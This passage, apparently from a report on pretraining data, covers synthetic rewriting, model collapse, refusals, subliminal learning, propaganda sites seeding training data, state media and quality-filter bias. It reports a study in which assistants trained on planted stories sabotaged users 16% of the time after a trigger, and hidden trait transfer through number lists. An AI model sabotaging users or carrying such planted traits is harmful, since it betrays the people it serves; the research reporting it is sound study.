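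Models trained only on rewritten pages did no better than models trained only on the original crawl. But models trained on a mixture of one third rewritten and two thirds original pages reached the same loss 5 to 10 times faster in long training runs. The best share of encyclopedia-like text was about 30% at every scale tested.

The textbook chapters were much less useful. Training on them alone gave clearly worse results than training on the crawl. In smaller runs, the best mixtures usually contained less than 5% textbook chapters. A mixture with one third textbook chapters overtook the plain crawl after about 20 billion tokens, but a mixture with two thirds never did. Kang and colleagues see the pattern that collapse theory predicts in the textbook results but not in the results for rewritten pages.

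It may seem odd that the mixture beat both of its ingredients. One possible reason is that ordinary web text is also an imperfect guide to the text a model should learn to predict. Dohmatob and colleagues' formula treats the real data as perfect. If the web text has a mismatch of its own, *a*², and the two mismatches are unrelated, the lowest possible error in a simple linear model becomes

(1 − *p*)²*a*² + *p*²*c*².

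When the mismatches are equally large, a mixture with one third synthetic text has a minimum error 5/9 (4/9 + 1/9) of what either source would give alone, because the errors partly cancel. Rewritten pages keep some of the original pages' faults, so the real benefit would be smaller, but the formula shows how imperfect synthetic text can help.

Kang and colleagues' results have other limits. The researchers used an unfiltered crawl as the baseline, so some of the gain may come from cleaning up pages that a good filter would have removed. They measured only how well the models predicted text, not how well the models answered questions. They also trained for a single generation, so the study can't show whether small losses would build up if the new models wrote the next round's data.

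Other studies that started with better data also found benchmark gains, as Nguyen and colleagues and Su and colleagues did when they mixed rewritten pages into good web text. *RePro*, a 2025 paper, trained a 4-billion-parameter model to rewrite pages, rewarding it for quality and faithfulness to the original. Adding its pages raised average accuracy on 22 tests by 4.7% to 14.0% relative to web text alone. *BeyondWeb* (2025), from the data-curation company DatologyAI, reports scores up to 2.6 percentage points higher than with the synthetic part of Nemotron-CC. DatologyAI sells this kind of work, so it has an interest in the result. *It's All Training* presents a recipe that uses only synthetic text.

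### What these methods add to a closed loop

A rewritten page contains information from its source. A model can rewrite a page about a village festival even if the festival never appeared in its training data, and the rewrite passes that fact to the next model. In a closed loop, a model can pass on only what it learned in training. This probably explains much of the difference between the rewritten pages and the textbook chapters in Kang and colleagues' experiment, since the chapters relied on what Mistral had learned in training. But the source has to contain something worth keeping, and the OneNote page from the first section did not.

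A stronger model can also add knowledge to the text it writes, because it has learned from more text than the model being trained. For rewriting, extra strength seems to help only up to a point. Kang and colleagues found that pages rewritten by an 8-billion-parameter Llama model were more useful than those from a 3-billion-parameter one. Pages from a 70-billion-parameter version were no better than the 8-billion model's, and in the encyclopedia style they were worse. A rewriter has to understand the page and follow instructions, but it doesn't need to know much about the subject.

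Selecting among a model's outputs adds information about which texts are good. Suppose 20% of a model's pages contain a serious error, and a checker rejects 90% of those and 10% of the sound ones. The share of faulty pages then falls from 20% to (0.2 × 0.1) / (0.2 × 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.9), or 2.7%. The checker must have information the model lacked, or at least be better at spotting errors than the model was at avoiding them.

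Selecting for typical text, by contrast, reduces variety. Drawing numbers from a bell curve and keeping only the middle half leaves about 14% of the variance after one round. That is a bigger loss than 100 rounds of ordinary refitting caused in the earlier example. A quality filter that prefers a standard style could therefore reduce variety much faster than sampling error does.

### Where ordinary web pages fit in

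LLM-written web pages have some of these advantages, but not reliably. A roofer who asks a chatbot for an "About us" page supplies the firm's name, town and services, which the model could not have known. Some publishers check the text before posting it, and readers or search engines may favour the more useful pages. But whoever runs the 18 sites probably hasn't read most of their 290,000 posts. Nobody chose any of these pages for their value as training data, and many may come from a cheap model given little instruction.

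The web also differs from the closed loop in Shumailov and colleagues' experiment because developers still have the old crawls and people keep writing. If about 24% of crawled pages contain LLM-written text, most pages are still human, though some of those pages are old. In Bakshi and Chakraborty's model, a 75% share of new human writing kept the long-run error within 7% of the error with human text alone. Real language models are far more complicated, but the theory gives no reason to think total collapse is close.

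Developers can limit synthetic data they generate themselves to 30% of the training mixture, but LLM-written text in a crawl is unlabeled and has to be detected first. Bakshi and Chakraborty give a formula for how an imperfect detector changes the mixture. At the error rates for English in the second section, a detector would miss 28% of LLM-written pages and wrongly remove 4.5% of human ones, which would lower the LLM-written share from 24% to about 8%. The LLM-written pages that remain would come mostly from models and publishers whose text the detector has trouble recognizing.

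Losing rare content is a more realistic risk than total collapse, but experiments have barely measured it at the scale of a modern training set. It would also be hard to tell whether machine-written text caused the loss, because quality filters remove unusual pages too, and models are slow to learn facts that appear only a few times.

The danger is probably greatest for languages with few speakers. English has a large stock of older human text and millions of people adding to it. Greenlandic has neither, so the share of new human writing in its training data could fall to the low levels at which Bakshi and Chakraborty's formula predicts large errors.

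## Do models pick up the habits and opinions of mass-produced text?

A model can pick up unwanted habits or political opinions in pretraining, even as it learns many facts. Chatbot transcripts contain polite refusals and the chatbot's name. State media and propaganda sites repeat the same opinions, often in nearly the same words. The model learns to predict all of this text, including the parts its developer would not want it to copy.

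### Refusals before assistant training

Base models can refuse harmful requests even though they only continue text. *Base LLMs refuse too*, a research post from 2024, tested three base models on 100 harmful requests. The base models refused 48% on average, while the assistants built from them refused 90%. Both groups refused only 3% of harmless requests. The researchers counted an answer as a refusal if it began with a stock phrase such as "I'm sorry" or "As an AI".

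Two of the models, Alibaba's Qwen 1.5 and Google's Gemma 2, came out after ChatGPT, and many of their refusals read like a chatbot's. They may have learned this from chatbot transcripts people posted online. But the third model, Meta's LLaMA 1, was trained on text from before ChatGPT and still refused about half the requests. Its refusals were short and blunt, and some gave as the reason that it didn't understand the request or didn't know how to help.

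Pythia, a model trained on a 2020 dataset called the Pile, refused 13% of the harmful requests when the prompt only labelled the two speakers "User" and "Assistant". When the prompt also described the assistant as helpful, detailed and polite, Pythia refused all of them, though its refusals were often incompetent. A base model continues whatever scene the prompt sets up, and in ordinary writing a polite assistant often declines to help with a crime.

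Readers of the post suggested other explanations for the newer models' refusals. Qwen 2's pretraining data included text written by earlier Qwen models and examples of instructions with answers, and Qwen 1.5's may have too. Google removed some unsafe text from Gemma 2's pretraining data, which would leave fewer examples of people complying with harmful requests. One of the researchers favoured a simpler explanation, that phrases like "Sorry, I can't help with that" are very common on the web.

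LLaMA 1 and Pythia show that a model can learn to refuse without training on chatbot transcripts. Transcripts may still explain why newer base models refuse in a chatbot's style, but nobody retrained the newer models without the transcripts to check.

A base model may also write refusals without having much of the preference for harmless tasks over harmful ones that developers want behind them. *Measuring the Assistant's Harmlessness Preferences on the User Turn* (Nguyen, 2026) found that this preference was small or close to zero in base models and emerged in later training.

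### Models that name the wrong maker

Some models name another company when asked who made them. A base model has little chance of learning its own name, because most pages about it appear after its developer has collected the training text. If a prompt sets up a conversation with an AI system and asks for the system's name, "ChatGPT" is a sensible guess.

Base models don't seem to learn much about being an AI. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) identified a direction in two finished assistants' internal activity that corresponds to their usual character. When the researchers strengthened the same direction in the assistants' base models, those models tended to describe themselves as helpful kinds of people. In *Who Put the I in AI?* (2026), Šekrst searched training data for the phrase "As an AI language model". The phrase never occurs in the Pile and is rare in Dolma, which includes some chatbot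 transcripts. It is common in the example conversations that developers used to turn the OLMo 2 base model into an assistant, and OLMo 2 began to speak as an AI by default only after that training. Šekrst's models had at most 1.4 billion parameters, and a crawl from 2026 would contain far more chatbot text than Dolma.

The available counts of models misidentifying their developer come from finished assistants. *Just Ask* (2026) found that 11 of 41 models named the wrong developer, most often OpenAI. In *STEMMA* (2026), models that made this mistake mostly named Anthropic, OpenAI or Google. The errors could come from transcripts in a web crawl or from a developer deliberately training on another company's output, and the wrong name alone isn't enough to tell which. *Just Ask* tentatively attributes them to the data used in later training.

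*I'm Spartacus, No, I'm Spartacus* (2024) describes a related error, in which a model gives links or documentation that belong to another company's model. It attributes this error mostly to general training data that mentions popular services. Later training can largely correct a wrong name. In *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025), four reasoning models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic gave the right model family in 314 of 320 trials.

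### Fingerprints of a training set

Pretraining text also affects a model's style in ways that people barely notice. In *Measuring Fingerprints of Web-filtered Text Datasets and Fingerprint Propagation Through Training*, Mansour and Heckel (2024) trained a small classifier to tell which of several filtered Common Crawl datasets a passage came from. It distinguished C4 from FineWeb 88% of the time. Two machine-learning researchers managed 63% on the same task, where guessing would give 50%.

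Mansour and Heckel generated text from three base models, each pretrained on a different dataset (RefinedWeb, DCLM or FineWeb-Edu), using a single token as the prompt. A classifier trained only on the original datasets matched the models' output to the right dataset 89.2% of the time, compared with 89.8% for text from the datasets themselves.

The datasets differ partly in formatting. For example, the software that extracted DCLM's pages often puts a blank line between sentences. But even after the researchers stripped the formatting from C4 and FineWeb, the classifier told them apart 72% of the time, and a simple method that used only word counts was right 63% of the time. So the choice of filter affects how a model writes as well as how it scores on tests.

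Models don't copy every feature of machine-written text. Chatbots often use headings, but Freeburg (2026), in *The Announcement Carries the Cue*, found that base models almost never added headings when continuing prose that had none. Chatbots probably pick up the habit in later training.

The same technique can hint at deliberate copying. Mansour and Heckel collected answers from seven assistants to questions from the OpenHermes instruction collection. Their classifier separated most pairs of assistants well but did no better than chance on GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3. A much stronger classifier still got 30% wrong on that pair. The two models were easier to tell apart on questions from two other collections, so the researchers suspect that DeepSeek, a Chinese company, trained its model on GPT-4o's answers to OpenHermes questions. They also showed that such training makes models harder to tell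 apart. After they trained a Qwen model on 30,000 of GPT-4o's answers, the stronger classifier's accuracy in separating the two fell from 97.4% to 79.8%. This is still indirect evidence about DeepSeek, whose training data is not public.

### Traits that pass through unrelated text

A model can also pick up a trait from text that never mentions it, which Cloud and colleagues (2025) called subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the procedure. Researchers tell one model, the teacher, that it loves cats, and have it continue lists of random three-digit numbers. They discard any output that contains anything but numbers, then train a second model, the student, on the rest. The student becomes more likely to answer "cat" when asked for its favourite animal.

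Cloud and colleagues found that this mostly works when teacher and student start from the same model. A simplified version of their mathematical argument shows why. Suppose that the teacher's parameters differ from the student's by a small change *d*. On any input, the teacher's output then differs from the student's by about *Jd*, where *J* describes how the output responds to small changes in the parameters. A training step that pulls the student's output toward the teacher's changes the student's parameters by about *ηJᵀJd*, where *η* is the step size. The overlap between this step and the teacher's change is

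*d* · (*ηJᵀJd*) = *η*|*Jd*|² ≥ 0.

The overlap is never negative, so imitating the teacher on any subject, even random numbers, tends to move the student toward everything that changed in the teacher, including its preference for cats. The argument doesn't apply if the student started from a different model, because its parameters don't correspond to the teacher's.

Later experiments found some transfer between different models, but much less. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) used small base models whose starting settings and training data are public. It counted the runs in which a student preferred the teacher's animal more than any comparison student did, and measured how much the preference had risen in those runs.

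| Teacher and student | Share of runs above every comparison student | Median rise in those runs (percentage points) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Same starting settings, training text in a different order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Different starting settings and order | 19% | 0.8 |
| Different sizes | 18% | 1.9 |
| Different designs | 14% | 2.5 |

*Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026) found a similar gap in larger models. A Qwen model that favored cats generated a million number sequences. After training on these sequences, another copy of Qwen named cats in 57% to 80% of its answers, and a Llama model in a few percent.

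The effect is also fragile. Nief and colleagues got a Qwen student to favour wolves in up to 50% of answers, compared with 9% before training, but only when the test used the same background instructions as the training. Without them, the figure was about 13%. The effect disappeared when they trained all of the model's parameters instead of a small add-on. Tang and colleagues did find transfer when doing so, though in a much smaller model.

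Web text transmits these hidden signals poorly. LLM-written pages come from many models and are mixed with human writing, and a new model usually starts pretraining from random weights that none of those models shared. Any signals should therefore be weak and mostly have conflicting effects on the new model. The danger is greater when a developer trains a model on the output of another version of the same model, as some do on purpose.

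A model can pick up habits that are visible in the text even if the model that wrote it had a different starting point. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* cites work in which traits passed between different model families through ordinary prose, which can carry much more meaning than numbers. The cheerful tone of LLM-written web pages, for example, could spread this way, but these experiments did not test that.

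### The Pravda network

Some publishers seem to want models to absorb their opinions. The Pravda network is a group of websites that publish pro-Russian articles in many languages, many of them machine-translated. VIGINUM, a French government agency, exposed the network in February 2024. According to *TildeOpen LLM* (2026), a report on an open language model, the network had more than 190 sites and published over 3.6 million articles that year, apparently more to influence AI training data than to reach human readers. This tactic is known as LLM grooming. TildeOpen's developers cite the network as a reason they apply special filtering to Russian-language text.

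In March 2025 NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, reported that ten leading chatbots had repeated the network's false claims in about a third of their answers. NewsGuard chose 15 claims that the network was spreading and asked about each one neutrally, with a leading question, and as someone who wanted to spread it. The result is therefore weak evidence of how often ordinary users see such claims.

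Alyukov and colleagues replied in the Harvard Misinformation Review later that year. In their test of four chatbots, 5% of answers repeated false claims and 8% referred to Pravda sites. This happened mostly on narrow subjects with little reliable coverage, which the researchers call data voids. They concluded that these gaps explain the problem better than grooming does.

Neither audit shows what the models learned in pretraining, because chatbots can also search the web while answering. A chatbot that links to a Pravda article probably found it through search. Search can return a false story published that morning, and blocking the site would fix that problem immediately, but a claim learned in pretraining stays in the model even with search turned off.

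Good evidence shows that retrieved pages can change a model's answers. In *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries*, Li, Haider and colleagues (2026) asked models about territorial disputes while supplying articles from one country's state media. The answers shifted toward that country's claims, most strongly when the articles came from its English-language outlets, which are aimed at foreign readers.

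The network's effect through pretraining is harder to estimate. Even if a crawl the size of Common Crawl's August 2026 release captured all 3.6 million articles, they would make up only about 0.17% of it, too little to change a model's general outlook much. But the network could supply nearly all the text about an invented story that nobody else covers. If such a story appeared on all 190 sites, a model might see it often enough to learn it, because deduplication rarely removes translated copies.

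### State media in training sets

Ordinary state media are a much larger source of political text than the Pravda network. Li and colleagues searched FineWeb and its multilingual counterpart for the sites of state-run and state-funded news outlets, including the BBC and Russia's RT. These outlets supplied between 0.2% and 0.6% of the English pages. The share was far higher in some smaller languages, such as Uyghur (17.8%) and Belarusian (7.8%).

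Among the English state-media pages, the share from outlets whose governments control their content rose from 39% in 2013 to 93% in 2025. Most of the recent rise occurred because independent broadcasters began blocking crawlers. The researchers applied 2025 labels to every year, so Voice of America and its sister stations count as controlled throughout, although they were classed as independent until 2024. With 2022 labels, the share rose from 33% to 82%.

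Counting pages by website misses copies on other sites. *State media control influences large language models* (Nature, 2026) looked for the text itself. Waight, Yang and colleagues collected about 530,000 newspaper articles that followed Chinese government scripts and about 200,000 articles from a Communist Party study app. They then searched 189 million Chinese pages in CulturaX, a training set made from Common Crawl, for any that shared many five-word sequences with these articles.

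About 3.1 million pages (1.64%) matched. Among pages that mentioned political leaders or institutions, up to 24% did. Only 12% of the matching pages were on known government or news sites, so most of the copying had happened elsewhere, and a filter that blocked those sites would miss 88% of the matching pages.

Commercial models had evidently been trained on such text too. Waight and colleagues picked 20-word phrases typical of the scripted articles and gave models the first ten words of each. The models completed between 3% and 10% of the phrases almost exactly, at least as often as they did for common phrases from other Chinese web pages.

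### What happens when a model trains on state media

To test whether this text changes a model's opinions, Waight and colleagues continued pretraining Llama 2 13B, whose original training data contained very little Chinese. They trained one version on scripted news and another on unscripted articles from state-controlled media, matching the two sets by topic and year. They trained a third on general Chinese web pages that did not match the state articles. All three versions then received the same training in following English instructions. The researchers used GPT-4o to compare each version's answers to 144 political questions with those of a Llama model that had received only the instruction training.

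After training on 6,400 scripted articles, the model gave the answer more favourable to the Chinese government almost 80% of the time, where 50% would mean no change. Training on unscripted news had a smaller effect. When asked in Chinese whether China is an autocracy, the original model answered yes, while the version trained on 64,000 scripted articles answered that China is a democracy.

The effect was strongest in Chinese and also appeared in other languages, especially Japanese, which shares many characters with Chinese. A repeat of the experiment used the newer Llama 3.1. But like the experiment with junk posts from Twitter/X, this one gave the models a concentrated dose at the end of training.

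The version trained on general web pages also became more favourable to the government, though less so. The team's tests of commercial models compared answers to the same questions in Chinese and English, and some of the difference between those answers may therefore come from Chinese text in general. Raters who did not know the original language judged GPT-3.5's Chinese answer more favourable to China's government 75% of the time. For questions about other subjects, they chose the Chinese answer 53% of the time, which is close to chance.

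The team then compared 37 countries, each home to at least 70% of a language's speakers. Where the press was less free, models' answers in the local language tended to be more favourable to the government than their answers in English. The pattern did not appear when they asked about the United States or China in the same languages, so it isn't just because some languages produce more favourable answers. Good Authority's *State media control impacts the output of US based LLMs* reports the same pattern for the newer GPT-5.5 in 38 countries.

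### Cause and correlation

The comparison between countries shows a correlation, and countries with little press freedom differ from others in many ways. They may have less political text online, or censors may have removed criticism from it. Developers' decisions also complicate comparisons between models. *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* points out that Chinese rules require companies to restrict politically sensitive content, so a Chinese model's answers may reflect those rules as well as its training text. *Large language models reflect the ideology of their creators* also notes that the effects of training data, supported languages and moderation policies are hard to separate.

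The evidence about base-model refusals and mistaken identity is also observational, so it shows what the models do but not which pages caused the behavior.

Experiments that change only the training text give firmer answers. Waight and colleagues' experiment showed that models can pick up opinions from that text, and *Story Imprinting* (2026) showed the same for habits. It trained assistants on stories in which one person asks another for advice. In some of the stories, the adviser turns to sabotage after a particular change in the other person's behaviour. With 100 such stories, 1.7% of the total, the assistant sabotaged users 16% of the time when their behaviour changed in the same way, and never when they stayed polite.

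These experiments, like those on subliminal learning, trained models that had already finished pretraining. The closest evidence on pretraining is Mansour and Heckel's finding that base models write recognizably like their training sets, which concerns style rather than opinions. No one has tested whether a 1.64% share of scripted text, spread through a whole crawl, changes a model's politics. A test would require training two models from scratch, with those pages removed from only one training set.

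## Whose writing do quality filters remove?

A quality classifier learns from example texts, and the people who wrote them do not represent all writers. Critics therefore argue that a filter that scores pages by their similarity to these examples also favors writers who are similar to the people who wrote the examples.

Critics of quality filters usually focus on the one for GPT-3, the language model that OpenAI introduced in 2020. OpenAI trained the filter to distinguish ordinary Common Crawl pages from Wikipedia articles, books and pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. Gururangan, Card and colleagues (2022) point out in *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?* that 71% of Reddit users in 2016 were male and that Wikipedia's editors are less likely to come from rural areas.

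### A test on school newspapers

Gururangan and colleagues rebuilt the filter from OpenAI's published description. Its classifier estimates the probability that a text is high quality, and that probability is the text's score. They ran the filter on 910,000 articles from 1,410 US high school newspapers and compared each school's average score with census data on its area.

Scores were higher for larger schools and for schools in richer, more urban and better-educated areas. Each effect was modest. Local home values had to double to raise a school's average by one percentage point. But the effects add up. Take a school with 2,000 students in an entirely urban county, where 60% of adults have degrees and the median home costs $800,000. Compare it with a school of 250 students in an entirely rural county, where 20% have degrees and the median home costs $100,000. The researchers' estimates imply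 a gap of

6.9 (location) + 2.4 (education) + 3.0 (home values) + 1.8 (school size) = 14.1 points.

Even so, all the factors in the analysis explained only 14% of the variation between schools, so a school's area is a poor guide to its score. Students' opinion pieces about Donald Trump and the presidential election scored 35 points higher than those about food, and those about sports scored 25 points higher than those about food. Articles that used "I", "we" or "you" scored about 5 points lower. Differences like these may explain some of the gap between rich and poor areas.

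The filter's scores had little to do with other standards of quality, so its higher scores for articles from wealthier schools don't show that those articles were better. News outlets that fact-checkers rate as unreliable scored about as well as reliable ones. For 12,100 essays from TOEFL, a test of English as a foreign language, the filter's scores barely correlated with the examiners' marks (0.12, where 1 would be perfect agreement). The essay question affected the filter's scores far more, and essays about advertising scored especially high. The filter also gave amateur fan fiction higher scores than poetry and plays that had won Pulitzer Prizes.

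### C4's banned words

A filter can remove more of some groups' writing than others' even if it doesn't use example texts. C4's builders dropped every page that contained a word from a list of obscenities, originally compiled to keep such words out of a search engine's suggestions. To see whose pages this removed, Dodge and colleagues sorted pages by dialect, using a program trained on tweets and census data for the places the tweets came from.

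| Most likely dialect of the page | Share removed by the word list |
| --- | --- |
| African American English | 42% |
| Hispanic-aligned English | 32% |
| Other | 7.2% |
| White-aligned English | 6.2% |

The list removed many pages that had little to do with obscenity. Only about 31% of the removed pages the researchers sampled were on mainly sexual topics, and the others included pages on medicine, law and politics. Of all the identity terms the researchers checked, those for sexual orientation were the most likely to appear on removed pages. In a small sample the researchers read, 22% of the removed pages that mentioned "lesbian" and 36% of those that mentioned "gay" were neither offensive nor sexual. Some of these pages were about same-sex marriage.

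The dialect figures are less certain than they look. African American English has its own grammar, as in "He be driving" for something he does regularly. For *Data Caricatures* (Deas, Vente and colleagues, 2025), three native speakers with training in linguistics read C4 pages that the same program had labelled as African American English. They found features of the dialect in only 23% of the pages labelled with the most confidence. Many of the mislabelled pages were lists of search terms and names of artists such as Lil Wayne, so some of the text behind the 42% figure was probably keyword spam.

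### Occupations, topics and regions

Web pages rarely include information about their authors, but many sites have an "about" page. For *AboutMe*, Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues (2024) collected these pages from 10.3 million English-language websites, along with one other page from each site. They then ran ten filters on the other pages, six for quality and four for language.

In one test, the researchers kept the highest-scoring tenth of all pages, and in another they removed the lowest-scoring tenth. A filter that ignored occupation would keep or remove about 10% of each group's pages. The copy of GPT-3's filter kept 38% of pages from news correspondents' sites and 37% from game developers'. It removed 33% of pages from home inspectors' sites and 24% from estate agents'. When the researchers used only Wikipedia articles as good examples, the filter instead favoured composers and sopranos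 most and wedding planners least.

These results partly support the charge. Changing the good examples changes whose pages survive, but mostly because different people write about different topics. In an analysis that considered several traits together, many topics affected quality scores more than the site's region or whether it belonged to an individual or an organization. Pages from people in less prestigious occupations scored slightly lower, while a country's wealth made no significant difference. The researchers had expected the filters to favour organizations, which can afford editors, but individuals' pages generally did better, even on the same topic.

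Region mattered more for language filters. One popular program was 2.4 times as likely to remove an English page from a site in Eastern Asia as one from a site in Northern Europe. Some of these pages also contained Chinese or another language, and others had product and place names that the program mistook for foreign text. Pages from Asia scored lowest with all four language filters, even after the researchers allowed for topic and length.

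### Audits of newer datasets

The dialect gap remains in newer datasets. Deas and colleagues used the same program to estimate the share of African American English in 12 collections, including these:

| Dataset | Share of documents labelled as African American English |
| --- | --- |
| RedPajama-v2 (lightly filtered) | 0.18% |
| C4 without the banned-word list | 0.11% |
| C4 | 0.07% |
| FineWeb | 0.03% |
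| DCLM | 0.01% |
| FineWeb-Edu | 0.0009% |

Most of these datasets come from different crawls, so the filters don't explain every difference. But FineWeb-Edu is a selection from FineWeb, and its labelled share is about 30 times smaller than FineWeb's. An educational classifier drops most informal writing, whatever the dialect, and would also drop the lists of rappers' names.

The researchers also tested 16 filters, and 13 gave lower scores to African American English than to White-aligned English. Two of the three exceptions had used Wikipedia articles as good examples, which weakens the simplest argument that such examples bias filters against African American English. However, the researchers chose the test pages with the same unreliable program, so some of these filters may have been right to score the pages low.

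Another audit, *What Are They Filtering Out?* (Stranisci and Hardmeier, 2025), counted the people mentioned in web pages rather than the people who wrote them. It applied seven filters to five samples from an August 2024 crawl, each containing about 128,000 mentions of people with Wikidata entries. C4's word list removed 4.2% of the mentions of Western women and 2.3% of those of Western men. Among the Western women whose mentions the word lists and toxicity filters removed, the most common occupation was pornographic actor. A quality classifier trained on pages linked from Reddit removed a larger share of the mentions of Western men (45%) than of Western women (33%).

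In the study, women made up 21.5% of all mentions before filtering. Their share fell only slightly, to 21.2%, after the word list was applied, and rose to 24.7% after the Reddit-based classifier. A filter trained on good examples chosen largely by men therefore doesn't always favour text about men.

Evidence on political slant is less direct, because nobody seems to have compared the politics of the pages in DCLM or FineWeb-Edu with the pages their classifiers rejected. *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* (Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2025) used language models to label documents from several other training sets as left-leaning, right-leaning or neutral. Left-leaning documents outnumbered right-leaning ones by 2.6 to 1 in the Pile and 2.3 to 1 in RefinedWeb, the two least curated sets. The ratio was 1.8 to 1 in Dolma 3 and 1.7 to 1 in a more heavily filtered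 set used later to train the same model.

If quality filters substantially raised the share of left-leaning text, the more filtered sets should have had higher ratios. But the sets differ in their sources, so the comparison doesn't rule out an effect. In Gururangan and colleagues' study, schools in Democratic-leaning counties tended to score higher, but those counties also tend to be more urban.

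### Filtering out LLM-written text

A developer worried about model collapse could run a detector on a crawl and delete every page it flags, but this might remove a lot of human writing by people who use English as a second language. In *GPT detectors are biased against non-native English writers* (2023), Liang, Yuksekgonul and colleagues tested seven detectors that were popular at the time. The detectors were nearly perfect on essays by American eighth-graders but flagged more than half of a set of human-written TOEFL essays. Liang's thesis, *Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing* (2025), reports an average false-positive rate of 61% on the 91 TOEFL essays, which came from a Chinese forum. Only two of them passed all seven detectors.

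The likely reason is that people with a smaller vocabulary choose more predictable words, which lowers a text's perplexity. When Liang and colleagues used ChatGPT to make the wording of the TOEFL essays sound more native, the detectors flagged far fewer of them. When they simplified the American essays, the detectors flagged more.

The best current detectors mislabel human writing far less often. *Synthetic Sources?* (2026) ran Pangram and GPTZero on 200 human texts, including news articles and Reddit posts, and neither flagged any. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) also found very low false-positive rates for both detectors on admissions essays from before ChatGPT, though the rates were higher when it counted the label "mixed" as AI use.

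A low average error rate could still hide a higher rate for a small group, but the average limits how high that rate can be. In the test by Visokay and colleagues, Pangram's paid detector flagged 2 of 20,100 pages from before 2022. If non-native writers wrote 5% of those pages, or 1,005, the detector wrongly flagged at most 0.2% of theirs. That is far below 61%, though the 61% came from exam essays rather than web pages. Length may matter too, and many web pages are under 300 words. *The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated* (2026) notes that Turnitin, which sells a detector, found a significant gap between native and non-native writers only in texts shorter than that.

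The paid detectors are also too expensive to run on billions of pages. The free version of Pangram makes more mistakes. In Visokay and colleagues' tests, it wrongly flagged human pages as machine-generated more often than Binoculars did on .com sites, but less often on .edu and .gov sites. A developer who used it as a filter would therefore lose human pages from some parts of the web more than from others.

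Even a perfect detector would change whose writing remains. It would delete 27.5% of pages on the least-linked sites and 11.6% on the most-linked ones, by Visokay and colleagues' estimates. The number of pages from the least-linked sites would therefore shrink by about 18% relative to the number from the most-linked sites (0.725 / 0.884 = 0.82).

Some of those pages contain a person's own ideas in language that a model has corrected. In *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity*, the detector Pangram flagged none of the original research abstracts from 2013 to 2015, but flagged 64% after a model had lightly edited them. In 2023, a non-native writer could avoid a false accusation by having ChatGPT improve the wording, but with a current detector the same help could get the page deleted.

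### The case for filtering anyway

An unfiltered crawl is still a selection, weighted towards whoever publishes the most pages. Even in RedPajama-v2, which has had little filtering, the program labelled only 0.18% of documents as African American English. Much of an unfiltered crawl is also spam, which reduces the share of all other writing, including that of small groups. Suppose a crawl has a million pages, and a filter removes 90% of the junk, 10% of the genuine pages in the majority dialect and 30% of those in a minority dialect.

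| | Before filtering | After filtering |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Junk | 600,000 | 60,000 |
| Majority dialect | 390,000 | 351,000 |
| Minority dialect | 10,000 | 7,000 |
| Minority share of all pages | 1.0% | 1.7% |
| Minority share of genuine pages | 2.5% | 2.0% |

This filter is clearly biased, yet the minority dialect makes up a larger share of the model's training data than before. The argument fails when a filter is strict enough to remove nearly all of a group's writing, as FineWeb-Edu's filter may do with African American English.

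In the formula by Nait Saada and colleagues, a page's score depends on how common its kind is among the good examples relative to the web. This is another partial defence, because a group that wrote few of the good examples can still have its pages score well if pages like them are even rarer on the web. But if the good examples contain nothing like the group's writing, the score is zero, however good the writing is.

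Filtering out a page also doesn't always harm its writer. Lucy and colleagues point out that some people would rather keep their pages out of training data, because nobody asked for their consent.

### Bias in trained models

All of these audits describe the text that filters keep or remove. There is much less evidence that a filter's choices make the trained model treat people differently.

Ceron and colleagues compared the political positions in training data with those the trained models expressed, and found an average correlation of 0.88 across eight policy issues. However, the positions in the four pretraining sets correlated with one another at 0.96, so a model would probably have matched a dataset it had never seen almost as well. The researchers say their result does not establish cause.

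Dodge and colleagues tested a model pretrained on C4. When asked questions such as which of two people of different ethnicities was a bad driver, it tended to favour Jewish people and disfavour Arabs. In C4, 73.2% of the emotionally loaded words near "Jewish" were positive, compared with 65.7% near "Arab". The gap was smaller in the dataset's New York Times articles and absent in those from Al Jazeera. Different sources might therefore produce a less biased model, but the researchers didn't test this by training one.

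Bias against dialect speakers is widespread in current models. *From a River in Gilead to the Inference Distributions* (2026) tested ten models from several parts of the world. Nine associated speakers of African American English with more negative traits when describing them as neighbours, and all ten did so when describing them as roommates. The paper attributes this to training data from the web, since the models otherwise came from very different places. That explanation doesn't separate the effect of filtering from the effect of the web itself, which contains plenty of prejudice about these speakers. Adding more text in a dialect might even increase the bias if much of that text is caricature. Deas and colleagues' readers found features of African American English in some C4 pages, and judged that 51% of those pages were probably not written by native speakers.

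The best evidence that filtering training text affects the model comes from tests of skills. In the comparison by Su and colleagues described in an earlier section, a stricter educational cut-off made a model better at science questions and worse at everyday descriptions. Researchers could run the same comparison with tests of how well models understand different dialects and how they describe the people who speak them.

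### Remedies and their cost

Since filters discriminate mostly by topic, the most direct remedy is to set a separate cut-off for each topic, or for each format, such as forum threads and product pages. The filter would then compare a home inspector's page with other pages about houses instead of with the news. The developer has to accept some pages with lower quality scores, but this doesn't have to hurt benchmark results. CuraWeb sampled for variety as well as quality and still raised benchmark scores, although it changed several other things too. However, a topic such as online gambling may consist mostly of spam, and a separate cut-off would keep some of it.

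Using several classifiers also reduces the influence of any one set of examples. Su and colleagues combined three classifiers, which kept more text and raised scores. For other languages, developers can use good examples from those languages instead of English ones. The measured benefit is mixed. In Turki and colleagues' tests, Nordic examples worked slightly better than French ones for choosing French pages.

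So far these remedies appear to lower benchmark scores little or not at all, but the scores are a poor measure of what the remedies are meant to achieve. Deas and colleagues note that standard benchmarks are unlikely to contain African American English, so a model could lose its ability to understand the dialect without scoring lower. The CuraWeb, Su and Turki experiments did not test whether the additional text came from writers whom earlier filters had excluded.

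Auditors can check whose writing a filter removes only if developers publish the filter and, ideally, the pages it removed. Dodge and colleagues could study C4's word list because they had versions of the dataset with and without it. Developers are becoming less open. Stranisci and Hardmeier surveyed 55 technical reports and found that most developers do not release the code for their filters, and that recent descriptions of the filters are often very vague.

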